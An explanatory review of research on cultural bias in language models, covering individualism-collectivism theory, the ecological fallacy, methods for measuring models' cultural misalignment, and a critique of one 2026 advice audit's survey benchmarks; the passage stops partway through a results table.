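# Cultural bias in language models' explanations of individualist and collectivist societies

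## What individualism, collectivism and cultural stereotyping mean

In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) asked Llama3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to answer as a Chinese, an Indian and an American spouse after a heated discussion about a new house, and to name and explain the spouse's feeling. The model gave shame for the Chinese spouse, citing Confucian harmony; frustration for the Indian spouse, citing family expectations; and anxiety for the American spouse, citing worry about the relationship.

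Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They often attribute the behavior of people in countries such as India or China to family duty, harmony and shame, and the behavior of people in countries such as the United States to personal choice and feeling. Social scientists drew the same contrast long before these models existed. They call a society individualist if it stresses personal choice and collectivist if it stresses obligations to family and other groups. Whether the models are biased in drawing this contrast depends partly on facts about people in these countries and partly on what the two terms mean, which researchers still dispute.

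### Where the contrast comes from

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede made the contrast measurable. In the 1970s he analyzed more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries. He recalls in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* that he first looked for patterns among individual employees, but got sensible results only when he compared countries' average answers. One of the dimensions he found was individualism versus collectivism, which he published in 1980.

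*New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) quotes in full Hofstede's definition, which concerns how far a society integrates its people into groups. In an individualist society, ties between people are loose, and everyone looks after themselves and their immediate family. In a collectivist society, people belong from birth to tight in-groups, often extended families with uncles, aunts and grandparents, which protect them "in exchange for unquestioning loyalty". Individualism does not mean egoism and collectivism does not mean closeness, according to the website that carries Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*. The site describes a collectivist society as one where people know their place, and compares them to atoms in a crystal and people in individualist societies to atoms in a gas.

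Harry Triandis, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, put goals at the centre. In *Collectivism v. Individualism* (1986) he separated cultures where personal goals mostly determine how people behave from cultures where goals shared with some group do. He later widened the definition to four attributes, which Triandis and Gelfand (1998), in *Converging Measurement of Horizontal and Vertical Individualism and Collectivism*, set out:

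- whether people define themselves in personal or in collective terms;
- whether their own goals or the group's take priority;
- whether they treat relationships as exchanges or as bonds to keep up for their own sake;
- whether attitudes or social norms do more to steer what they do.

Triandis and Gelfand compare these attributes to the feathers and wings that define a bird, since many species can share them and still differ greatly. They distinguish vertical patterns, which accept hierarchy, from horizontal ones, which assume that people are much alike. In their questionnaire, agreeing that one must care for one's family even when it means sacrificing what one wants indicates vertical collectivism, while feeling proud when a co-worker wins a prize indicates horizontal collectivism. A model that explains an Indian or Chinese person only by duty and obedience therefore describes one kind of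 collectivism and omits the others.

In *Culture and the Self*, Markus and Kitayama (1991) applied the contrast to people's "construal" of the self, meaning how they understand themselves in relation to others. People with an independent construal understand their own behaviour mainly through their own thoughts and feelings, while people with an interdependent construal see it as depending on what the others in a relationship think, feel and do. Markus and Kitayama found the clearest examples of the independent view in the United States and Western Europe. They ascribed the interdependent view to Japan and other Asian cultures, and also to African, Latin American and many southern European ones. They expected these views to affect emotion too. Anger, for example, both expresses and promotes an independent view of the self, so it may be less common among people with an interdependent view.

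They qualified these claims more than later summaries tend to. They described the two construals as general tendencies that appear when the members of a culture are considered as a whole, and noted that individuals within a culture vary. They also wrote that even the prototypical American self may best fit White middle-class men of Western European descent. The psychologist David Matsumoto later concluded in *Culture and self* that the evidence "severely challenges" the theory. The original qualifications matter here because Kamruzzaman and colleagues noticed that some of their models' explanations seemed to repeat textbook values from this literature.

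Hofstede's dimension describes societies, while Markus and Kitayama's construals describe how people see themselves. Kitayama and Salvador (2023), in *Cultural Psychology*, consider the two close enough to use interchangeably. Komisarof and Akaliyski say researchers should not conflate them. The stricter position looks safer for judging a language model, because users often ask about a person, such as a spouse, patient or colleague, while the research behind the answer is often about a country.

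Markus and Kitayama also argued that psychologists had mistaken one Western view of the self for human nature. In 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues made the same criticism and coined the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the societies from which most psychology samples come. They contended, as Kitayama and Salvador recount, that these societies are psychological outliers because they emphasise independence so strongly. If so, a model that treated the habits of American undergraduates as the human norm would misdescribe most of humanity.

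### What a country score is

Hofstede's index gives each country one score for individualism, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. The scores are based on a survey that asked employees how important various features of an ideal job were to them. Enough time for personal or family life, freedom to approach the work in their own way, and challenging tasks counted towards individualism. Training opportunities, good physical working conditions and full use of their skills counted towards collectivism.

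No item in the index covers duties to relatives, and wanting time for one's family counts as individualist. Kitayama and Salvador see no clear rationale for that item or the one on training, but they acknowledge that the index separated Western from non-Western countries.

A score of this kind is an average over respondents, and the original respondents all worked for one company, in 1967 and 1973. *The maps of the 6-D Model of National Culture*, published by the consultancy The Culture Factor, says that a score has meaning only in comparison with other countries. A score of 80 does not mean that 80 per cent of the population are individualists, or that a typical citizen is. Geert Hofstede's site calls its world maps rough "climate maps" and adds that there can be quite a bit of variation inside each country. The maps are therefore a fair guide to broad differences between countries but a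 poor guide to a particular person or place.

### From a national average to a person

Averages can mislead. Suppose a test measures how individualist each person is, from 0 to 100, and the average score is 55 in country X and 45 in country Y. In both countries the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of their country's average.

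If a survey found a ten-point gap like this, a newspaper could fairly call X the more individualist country. But 37 of every 100 people in X score below 50, and 37 of every 100 in Y score above it, so anyone who used nationality alone to guess which side of the midpoint a person fell on would be wrong more than a third of the time. If we drew one person at random from each country, the person from Y would be the more individualist about 32% of the time. If the two populations were equal in size, nationality would account for a tenth of the variance in scores, and differences between people within each country would account for the rest.

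Real data also seem to show that nationality is a weak basis for guessing what a given person cares about. *How much does national culture constrain organizational culture* reports that Gerhart and Fang reanalysed Hofstede's data in 2005 and found that country explains only a small percentage of the variance in individuals' values. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. It used three datasets, the largest of which covered 84,887 people in 62 countries and came from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey that researchers often use as the human benchmark for models. This result concerns values in general, so countries may still differ consistently on particular questions, such as those about family.

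Inferring a person's traits from a group's figures is a mistake that sociologists call the ecological fallacy. A less obvious form of it involves correlations. Richer countries tend to be more individualist, but that is no reason to expect the richer of two neighbours in Delhi to be the more individualist, because a correlation between national averages can vanish or even reverse among individuals. Hofstede objected to applying his national dimensions to individuals. In his BBVA OpenMind essay, he cites a review of 180 studies that used his framework, at least 100 of which had done this, and warns that it can lead to stereotyping. Language models presumably learned from some of those studies.

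### Stereotypes, essentialism and three kinds of claim

A stereotype is a general belief about a group that someone applies to individual members without further evidence about them. A statistically accurate belief can still be a stereotype. Cultural essentialism is the stronger belief that a culture is a fixed inner nature that all its members share and that explains what they do. Hofstede's wording can come close to this. He defined culture as "the collective programming of the mind" and held that children acquire national values before age ten and that these values take generations to change, although in the same essay he described a society as made up of very different individuals.

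A model can make three different kinds of claim in nearly the same words. "More people in India than in the United States say that family duty weighs on a couple choosing a house" is a comparison. "People in India say this" is a generalisation, and adding "because of their culture" turns it into an explanation.

Each needs its own evidence. If 40 of every 100 Indians and 25 of every 100 Americans said it (invented figures again), the comparison would be true but the generalisation would be false of most Indians. If 90 of every 100 Indians said it, the generalisation would be a reasonable rule of thumb, but the explanation would still be unproven. Perhaps the parents are paying for the house, or pensions are small and the parents will need a room in it. To support the cultural explanation, a researcher would have to compare people with similar money and housing but different cultural backgrounds,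 and few surveys allow that. These gaps are easy to miss in ordinary English, because a sentence like "Indians value family" gives no number or cause and readers can assume both.

Cultural explanations are also hard to refute. Kitayama and Salvador cite evidence that East Asians are far more vigilant than European Americans against sabotage by members of their own group. They argue that this vigilance, which looks individualist, may instead grow out of collectivist ties, since people who cannot easily leave a group have reason to guard against its other members. They may well be right, but if self-sacrifice and self-protection can both express interdependence, then attributing someone's action to a collectivist culture does very little to predict what they will do next. Kitayama and Salvador accept that the field needs more specific theories here. The Llama model's appeal to Confucian values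 on behalf of one imaginary spouse is an explanation of this kind, and no evidence supports it.

### How a language model comes to give such answers

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, it processes enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the words people actually wrote more probable. The model's descriptions of India, for example, come from patterns in what people have written, whether they were Indian novelists, foreign travel writers or management professors who use Hofstede's scores.

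The developers then turn the model from a text predictor into an assistant through post-training. They give it example answers to imitate. They also collect ratings of its answers from annotators (people who label data or rate model answers) or automated systems, and adjust the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The best-known form of this rating-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A cultural slant can enter at either stage, through who wrote the training text and whom they wrote about, or through what raters considered a sensible answer to a question about one's mother. Kamruzzaman and colleagues attribute model biases primarily to web text. Their experiment recorded the models' answers but not how training had changed them, so it cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

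Most studies of the subject examine how a model portrays a country by using a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a given kind of person. One such prompt begins "Adopt the identity of a person from Zambia". The instruction changes the text that the model continues but leaves the numbers inside the model the same. When Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked Gemma2, a model from Google, for the main emotion after a big fight with one's parents, it answered anger for the American persona and sadness for the Zambian one. Researchers may also ask for a rationale, the model's written explanation of its answer. The model generates the rationale by the same process as the answer, and the rationale may not give the answer's actual cause. The method is also awkward because the prompt asks the model to answer as one person, but the researchers treat the reply as a description of a whole country.

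There are four competing explanations for the pattern, and different ones could hold for different models or questions. One is that models impose Western individualism through a Western default, a tendency to answer as Western respondents would even when the question concerns other people or names no country. Other critics say that models stereotype collectivist societies by describing Chinese or Indian people almost entirely in terms of their obligations. Models may also reproduce real differences that people in these countries report in surveys. Finally, some of the pattern may come from the tests, because their results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the answer options and the choice of human benchmark.

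## How researchers measure cultural bias in model output

Showing that a model misdescribes Indians requires comparing something it wrote with something Indians told a researcher. Researchers obtain the model's text in at least five ways, and a model can look fair with one method and badly biased with another.

### Ways of getting an answer

The simplest method is to ask the model a question from a human survey, such as how important God is in your life, without naming a country. The reply indicates how the model answers when the prompt doesn't steer it toward a culture, so this is the usual test for a Western default. The reply is not a self-report like a person's, because a model has no faith or family to report on.

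Even so, the result depends on what researchers compare a model's default answers with. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate how appropriate 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation were. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States. But when the default ratings were compared with those that people in 90 societies had given the same combinations, the United States was only the 4th to 24th closest match, depending on the model.

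A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a person of a given nationality, and sometimes of a given age, sex and level of education. Kamruzzaman and colleagues gave personas from 110 countries 7,665 emotional events, using three wordings of the instruction. Because only the country changes between prompts, researchers can tell that the country name alters the answer, but not whether the answer from a Zambian persona is the most common one in Zambia, one near the middle of the range, or the one that would most clearly mark the speaker as Zambian. Age, sex and education do little to narrow these possibilities. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, cite an analysis by Hu and Collier in which such traits explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks.

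Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by asking the model to estimate a country's average. In their main test, Eriksson and colleagues asked what average rating survey participants in a named society would give. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, used a similar method for the moral norms of 48 nations, with survey data from 90,802 people as the benchmark. The estimate and the survey average are in the same units, so any difference between them is the model's error, provided the survey is sound. About 70% of the participants in the survey that Eriksson and colleagues used were students, though limiting the comparison to students barely changed the results. This format tests knowledge of a population, so a model could pass and still give users in Delhi and Denver identical advice.

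Asking models for advice is closer to ordinary use than giving them a values questionnaire. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage and contradicting a manager, each ending "What should I do?", and put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some versions added a sentence such as "I am from India", some were in the user's language, and some had both. Jeripity Venkata argues that a model may give suitable answers when a questionnaire is obviously about values, but then advise people differently. This is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because it did not give the same models a questionnaire.

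Advice also has no obvious correct answer. A survey can show what Indians on average think of divorce, but a good adviser would not necessarily repeat that view to a woman who is already thinking of leaving her husband. People who write to a chatbot about an arranged marriage also probably do not represent their country as a whole.

Finally, researchers can study text that models write freely, such as stories or the rationales they give for their answers. For *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues collected about 650,000 short stories in ten languages from 23 models. Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as a low income, and the researchers recorded which other traits the models added. Free text can reveal which themes come up when no answer option suggests them, but someone has to interpret it.

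Changing the test format can reverse the conclusion about whether a model is biased. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write down the social norms implied by the plots of Chinese, Indian, Iranian and American films. Raters with roots in those countries found its norms less stereotypical than those people had written. The researchers then asked the model to rate norms as a person from each country would. GPT-4o mostly disagreed with "It is bad to work all of the time" when answering as a Chinese person, while Chinese annotators moderately agreed. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training had hidden the stereotypes without removing them. However, they used 338 norms chosen largely because people had rated them highly stereotypical, and they base their argument on a few examples. The study therefore shows that a rating task can reveal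 stereotypes that free text did not, but not how often this happens.

### Misalignment and exaggeration

Suppose a survey asks how far duty to one's family should come before one's own wishes, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average is 3.8 in India and 3.2 in the United States. These figures are invented, as are those for two models that answer the same question for each country. The most common measure is signed misalignment:

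signed misalignment = model mean − human mean

Model A gives 4.6 for India and 2.4 for the United States, so its misalignment is +0.8 for India and −0.8 for the United States. Model B gives 2.9 and 2.8, so its misalignment is −0.9 and −0.4. A negative misalignment means that the model is more individualist than the country's people.

The exaggeration ratio compares the gaps between the countries:

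exaggeration ratio = (model mean for India − model mean for US) ÷ (human mean for India − human mean for US)

| | India | United States | Gap | Exaggeration ratio | Average misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Model A | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Model B | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.65 |

Model A overstates the difference between Indians and Americans by a factor of 3.7, yet its average misalignment is exactly zero because its errors for the two countries cancel out. A study that reported only this average would find bias in Model B but not in Model A. Model B does lean individualist, and it also nearly erases the gap between the countries. Averaging the absolute errors gives 0.8 for A and 0.65 for B, which shows that both models are wrong but not that A exaggerates the gap while B shrinks it.

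This is a practical problem. Jeripity Venkata reports a pooled misalignment of +0.76 towards individualism, an average that combines +1.85 for Nigeria with −0.43 for Japan. To obtain such figures, the study had two other language models rate each piece of advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). It then subtracted the country's average on a related World Values Survey item, which it had stretched or squeezed to fit the same range:

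rescaled mean = 1 + 4 × (country mean − lowest possible answer) ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

In the paper's example, India's rescaled mean on a question about gender roles is 2.08. If advice to an Indian user scored 3.9, its misalignment would be +1.82.

The subtraction is inexact because a 3 from a judge who reads advice may not mean the same as a 3 from a survey respondent, even though both scales run from 1 to 5. If judges rate the same view half a point higher than respondents do, every misalignment figure is half a point too high. Comparisons between two versions of the same prompt, for instance with and without "I am from India", avoid this problem because the survey figure cancels out. The paper also lists Q75 as the question on gender roles and Q45 as the one on divorce, but in the seventh wave of the WVS, Q75 is about confidence in universities and Q45 is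 about respect for authority. Unless these are misprints, the study compared advice with answers to unrelated questions.

The exaggeration ratio can also be unreliable because it divides by the human gap. If the true gap in the invented survey could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 because of sampling error, Model A's ratio could be anywhere from 5.5 to 2.75. Where two countries hardly differ, the ratio can be enormous even if the model is off by only a tenth of a point. A negative ratio means the model puts the two countries in the wrong order.

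With many countries, researchers can replace the two gaps with the standard deviations of the country averages. Eriksson and colleagues call the result compression. For each of their 150 items, they divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages, then averaged the ratios. The four models scored between 0.43 and 0.49, so on average their estimates varied less than half as much across societies as the survey averages did. A standard deviation doesn't depend on which society has which value, so a model that ranked every society in reverse could still score a perfect 1. They therefore also correlated the estimates with the survey averages, and found average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33.

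A ratio above 1 does not always mean that a model exaggerates national differences. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) measured how much more emotional various models portrayed women as being than men. The range of results was 2.54 times the range across countries in human data. But the lowest figure came from the Korean model HyperCLOVA X answering in English, and the highest came from Claude answering in Korean. The ratio therefore combines differences between models with differences between languages, and does not show that any one model exaggerates the contrast between two countries.

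### Comparing whole sets of answers

An accurate average can still conceal lost variation. The spread ratio measures this within one country:

spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers ÷ standard deviation of people's answers

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and a ratio of 0 means it always gives the same answer. Calculating the ratio requires many answers from the model, which researchers usually get by repeating a prompt. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues put each persona prompt 190 times to six models (DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B). The answers varied so little that the researchers had to abandon analysis of variance, the statistical test used in the human study they were following.

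It is debatable how much this reveals about the model's picture of a country. People's answers vary because their lives differ, whereas a model's repeated answers to one prompt vary only because it picks each word partly at random. A model might contain the information that Mexicans disagree about something and still give the likeliest answer every time. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a study in which Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto asked models to state what percentage of a group would choose each option. The stated percentages came closer to the human figures than repeated answers did. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) proposes another remedy, building a varied set of personas from the values that real survey respondents reported.

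The Wasserstein distance captures errors in both the average and the spread. It is the average distance that one set of answers would have to move to match another. Suppose four Indians answer the family-duty question with 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model with an Indian persona answers 4 each time. The means are 3.5 and 4, so the signed misalignment is only 0.5. To match the model's answers, the 2 must move two points, the 3 and the 5 must move one point each, and the 4 stays. The total is four points, which divided by four answers gives a Wasserstein distance of 1.0.

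Pairing answers by hand is impractical with thousands of respondents. The same result comes from cumulative shares. Let H(k) be the share of people who answered k or lower, and M(k) the same share for the model:

W = |H(1) − M(1)| + |H(2) − M(2)| + |H(3) − M(3)| + |H(4) − M(4)|

In the example, the human shares are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the model's are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The differences are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which again add up to 1.0. The formula leaves out 5 because everyone has answered 5 or lower. Many studies then divide by the largest possible distance, here 4, to get a score between 0 and 1.

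The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the means, and it is larger whenever some answers would have to move up and others down. It also accounts for the order of the options, so mistaking a 5 for a 4 adds less to the distance than mistaking it for a 1. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common alternative that Liu and colleagues used, counts those two mistakes equally. But the Wasserstein distance has no sign, so researchers also need the signed misalignment to tell whether a model is too individualist or too collectivist.

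Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three models, Gemma3-12B, the Polish Bielik-11B and Qwen3-4B, to answer as 63 kinds of people and rate how important God was in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10. Among real American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% had answered 10, and the other answers were spread widely. Bielik answered as such a man 100 times and chose 5 in 90% of cases. The distance between the human and model answers was 0.365 of the maximum, or about 3.3 points on the ten-point scale. Detailed personas make for vivid comparisons, but the human data quickly become less reliable as the groups get smaller. Some human groups had as few as ten members, and for the smallest groups the 95% confidence interval was about 0.30 wide, nearly as large as the distance in this example.

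### Scoring explanations

None of these formulas applies directly to written explanations, such as a paragraph about Confucian harmony. Researchers can turn such explanations into data with topic modelling, in which a program groups texts with similar content and lists the words typical of each group. Kamruzzaman and colleagues sampled 2,000 examples, asked four models (Gemma2-9B, Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini) to explain their answers, and ran the explanations through a topic-modelling program called BERTopic.

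The topic lists support the contrast between duty and personal feeling less clearly than the quoted examples do. For China, one large group of 27 explanations centred on harmony, respect and culture. For India, the largest groups concerned grief, remorse and disappointment, while the group about shame, reputation and community contained only five explanations. Grief was also among the largest groups for the United States. Some groups were not meaningful topics. The largest for China was characterised by words such as "or", "and" and "is", and one for the United States consisted of refusals to answer.

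*Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) distinguishes a stereotype's direction from its representativeness. Direction is where a group stands on a dimension, such as from cold to warm. Representativeness is how much of the stereotype concerns that dimension, at either end. Counting topics captures representativeness, which a rating scale misses. Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and similarly competent, but when they list traits freely, they mostly give words about warmth for nurses and words about competence for doctors.

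Nicolas and Caliskan used social categories familiar in the United States to look for the same separation in GPT-3.5 and in SBERT, an older model that represents sentences as numbers. Direction explained only 3% to 6% of the variation in representativeness. The separation was less sharp when they replaced the category names with surnames typical of ethnic groups. With surnames, direction explained 37% of the variation for warmth in GPT-3.5.

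A model could correctly rate family duty at 3.8 for India and 3.2 for the United States and still mention family in 80 of 100 explanations of what Indians do and only 20 of 100 for Americans. Any formula that uses only the ratings would show no error. To judge whether 80 is too many, a researcher would need explanations from Indians and Americans themselves, coded in the same way.

Human coders can judge qualities that word counts can't measure. Liu and colleagues had five people with a background in the relevant country rate each norm from 1 to 5 for accuracy and cultural specificity, and say whether it reinforced a stereotype. Separate ratings are useful because a norm can be both accurate and stereotypical. Indian raters agreed that "It is commendable to marry within your own religion" was accurate, for example, but also judged it highly stereotypical. Across all the norms, the more culture-specific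 ones tended to be more stereotypical, with a correlation of 0.46. A model that avoids stereotypes by writing only bland, universal norms will therefore score well on stereotyping but badly on cultural specificity, as GPT-4o did.

Le Jeune and colleagues also assessed harm separately from truth. They kept only pairs of traits that occurred together in a model's stories at least twice as often as chance would predict, then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each pairing reinforced a harmful stereotype and whether it was common in reality. Because the threshold compares a model's stories only with its other stories, a pairing can pass it and still be rarer in the stories than in life. The method therefore finds associations but cannot by itself detect exaggeration. A British panel may also miss what would offend readers in India or China.

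Because human coding is slow, many studies use another language model as the judge, but this method has its own faults. Jeripity Venkata used two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, to rate how individualist the advice was. Their scores correlated at 0.575, which means they shared about a third of their variance.

The most elaborate scheme of this kind comes from Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin description, which records what someone did, and thick description, which interprets what it meant. In their thin test a model only says whether some behaviour is acceptable in a given culture. In the thick test it also writes a short explanation, which GPT-5 scores from 0 to 1 on one of four qualities, each tied to a different set of scenarios:

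- coverage: whether the explanation includes every essential part of the norm on record;
- specificity: whether it gives the norm of the particular ethnic, religious or regional group and not just a national one;
- connotation: whether it interprets a cultural symbol correctly;
- coherence: whether it connects the person, the situation and the norm.

Vo and Koyejo tested ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1-70B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen 2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3. Coverage ranged from 0.40 to 0.55 and specificity from 0.39 to 0.58, so even the best models often left out part of a norm or missed the subgroup. Connotation ranged from 0.54 to 0.79 and coherence from 0.30 to 0.81. Three people also scored 400 of the responses, and their scores correlated with those of the judge, GPT-5, at 0.72 to 0.81. Some disagreements between GPT-5 and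 the human raters occurred because length was mistaken for coherence.

Vo and Koyejo conclude that thin tests overestimate cultural competence, though their accuracy figures are more mixed. Models usually judged more scenarios correctly in the thin test, but they scored higher in the thick test, at 0.74 against 0.67, on a measure that gives each type of answer equal weight. The four qualities also cannot be compared directly, because a low score for coverage may only reflect harder scenarios.

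CURE's judge checks an explanation against a recorded norm, not for stereotyping. None of the four scores falls if the explanation treats that norm as true of everyone in the group. If the recorded norm was harmony, an answer that attributed a Chinese wife's shame to Confucian harmony could score well on coverage and coherence even if few Chinese wives would recognise themselves in it.

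## The view that models impose Western individualism, above all on family questions

According to this view, language models advise everyone as if personal autonomy came first. The Indian psychologist Prerna Kohli gives the example of telling someone to "set a boundary" with relatives. Kohli writes that this is sound advice where people choose their relationships, but in a family built on obligation it can come across as a declaration of war. People in such families usually reach the same result slowly and indirectly, so that nobody loses face. Kohli blames training on Western psychological writing but offers no data on what models advise. One participant in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a study of how people use AI to manage their relationships, had a similar impression, calling ChatGPT "rooted in a Western mindset" and reporting that it encourages people to say what they want.

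Some academic critics see a broader bias. According to USC Dornsife, a review of recent studies supervised by the psychologist Morteza Dehghani concluded that models often align with "WHELM" (Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male) perspectives. This is more worrying because so many people ask models for advice. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues analysed 68,000 prompts from two public collections in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) and found that between 2023 and 2026 people increasingly asked models to settle personal questions for them, especially younger users.

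The view holds that models favour autonomy, and that they favour it more than the people they advise do. Researchers can test the first claim by reading the advice. Testing the second also requires good evidence of how much those people favour autonomy, and most of the difficulties come from this requirement.

### From questionnaires to advice

The early evidence came from questionnaires. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that GPT models answered the World Values Survey (WVS) more like people in countries culturally close to the United States, according to Haslett, Huang and colleagues in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025). Also in 2023, Yong Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT a 24-item questionnaire based on Hofstede's dimensions in five languages. ChatGPT's answers were highly individualist in all five, according to Jeripity Venkata. OpenAI has since replaced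 those models, and neither study tested the advice the models give.

*How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2024) compared models' advice for users from 36 countries with Hofstede's country scores. It found that the models recognised that values differ between countries but did not always follow those values in their advice. The scores are a weak benchmark for family questions because none of the items behind them covers duties to relatives.

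### An audit of advice in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata's April 2026 audit tests the view more directly. In most of its ten dilemmas, what the user wants conflicts with what relatives, a boss or a community expect. In one, the user's family is already planning a wedding to a respectable person the user feels nothing for. In another, the eldest child of ageing parents has a job offer abroad. A third user has had severe anxiety for almost a year and wants to see a therapist, as a doctor recommended, but the family fears the shame if people find out.

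The imaginary users came from Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, the United States and Japan. Each dilemma had versions that named the user's country, used its language or did both. It also had a plain English version that named no country, which the audit ran only once, as the American baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 answers in all. The published gaps are the judges' scores, from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), minus the survey benchmarks.

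Overall, the advice was more individualist than the benchmark, with a gap of +0.76. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India. Japan (−0.43) was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the benchmark. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (+0.89) had similar gaps, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller one (+0.46).

The gap varied widely by topic. It was widest for a wife whose husband expects her to give up her career (+1.85), followed by the arranged marriage (+1.78) and an unhappy marriage with young children (+1.44). It was close to zero when a religious event clashed with a professional opportunity (−0.04). When the user wanted to challenge a manager, the models tended to advise caution, and the gap was slightly negative (−0.26).

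Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models push users in collectivist societies towards Western values and treat Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype of hierarchy and group loyalty. Both conclusions depend on the survey benchmark.

### What the survey questions actually asked

The audit used five WVS items for its ten dilemmas. The variable list that the World Values Survey (2023) supplies with version 5.0 of its seventh wave, the version the audit cites, shows that Q71 and Q31 are mislabelled as well as Q75 and Q45:

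| Item | Dilemmas it served | Subject according to the audit | Actual subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Career against parents' wishes; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | A wife's career | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Q45 | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
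| Q31 | Eldest child abroad; reporting a relative | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q6 | Therapy; religious event against career | Religion | Importance of religion in life |

Only the religion item matches its label, so eight of the ten dilemmas have a benchmark on the wrong subject. Even that item is an odd measure of what people think of therapy.

The values suggest that the data come from the wrong items, and that the item numbers are not just misprints. On the supposed divorce item, Germany scores 2.35 and India 2.39, which would make Germans slightly more opposed to divorce than Indians. On the supposed authority item, Mexico has the highest possible score for individualism and China the lowest. That ranking is plausible for distrust in government but strange for deference to parents and doctors.

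As a check, Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o match the dilemmas to survey topics, and its answers agreed with seven of the ten choices. But GPT-4o had to choose from the same five variables, so if the prompt used the same wrong labels, the check could not have revealed the error.

The rescaling also seems to have gone wrong. In the audit, a benchmark of 5.00 means a country average at the end of the answer scale, which requires every respondent to give the same extreme answer. Japan's benchmark on Q45 is 5.00, but in the World Values Survey 80.6% of Japanese respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing, 16.7% did not mind and 1.8% called it a good thing. The audit's own formula converts those answers to about 4.6. It also gives about 4.2 for the survey's respondents in Germany on Q31, where the audit has 5.00, and about 3.6 for those in the United States on Q71, where the audit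 has 4.10.

One possible reason is that the calculation used the lowest and highest country averages as the ends of the scale, when it should have used the lowest and highest possible answers. That would greatly exaggerate the differences between countries' answers, and a one-point gap between advice and benchmark would then have no clear meaning.

These errors invalidate the Japan result. The advice to Japanese users scored between 3.50 and 3.90, about the same as the advice to Chinese and Mexican users. The gap is negative only because Japan's benchmark is high, and for both marriage dilemmas that benchmark reflects Japanese people's dislike of greater respect for authority. When Jeripity Venkata left out the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, the gap grew to −0.48, but five of the seven remaining dilemmas also used mislabelled items. The audit provides no evidence about Japanese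 people's views on family, though they may well be more individualist than their reputation suggests.

A correct benchmark would not necessarily favour the models. The World Values Survey (WVS) has suitable questions on obedience in children (Q17), the duty to care for an ill parent (Q38) and whether divorce is justifiable (Q185). In China, 98% of respondents agreed that children have a duty to care for an ill parent, 62% of them strongly. That is about 1.4 on the audit's scale, whereas the question about business executives put China at 3.08. Using the question about ill parents instead would therefore shift China's gap on the eldest child's job abroad about 1.7 points in the individualist direction. However, someone can accept the duty of care and still think that the eldest should take the job and send money home.

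### What is left of the audit

The judges' scores for the advice did not depend on the survey, so comparisons between them are still informative. With an English prompt that named no country, the advice averaged 4.23. The averages for the other countries were:

| Country | Own language, no country named | Own language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
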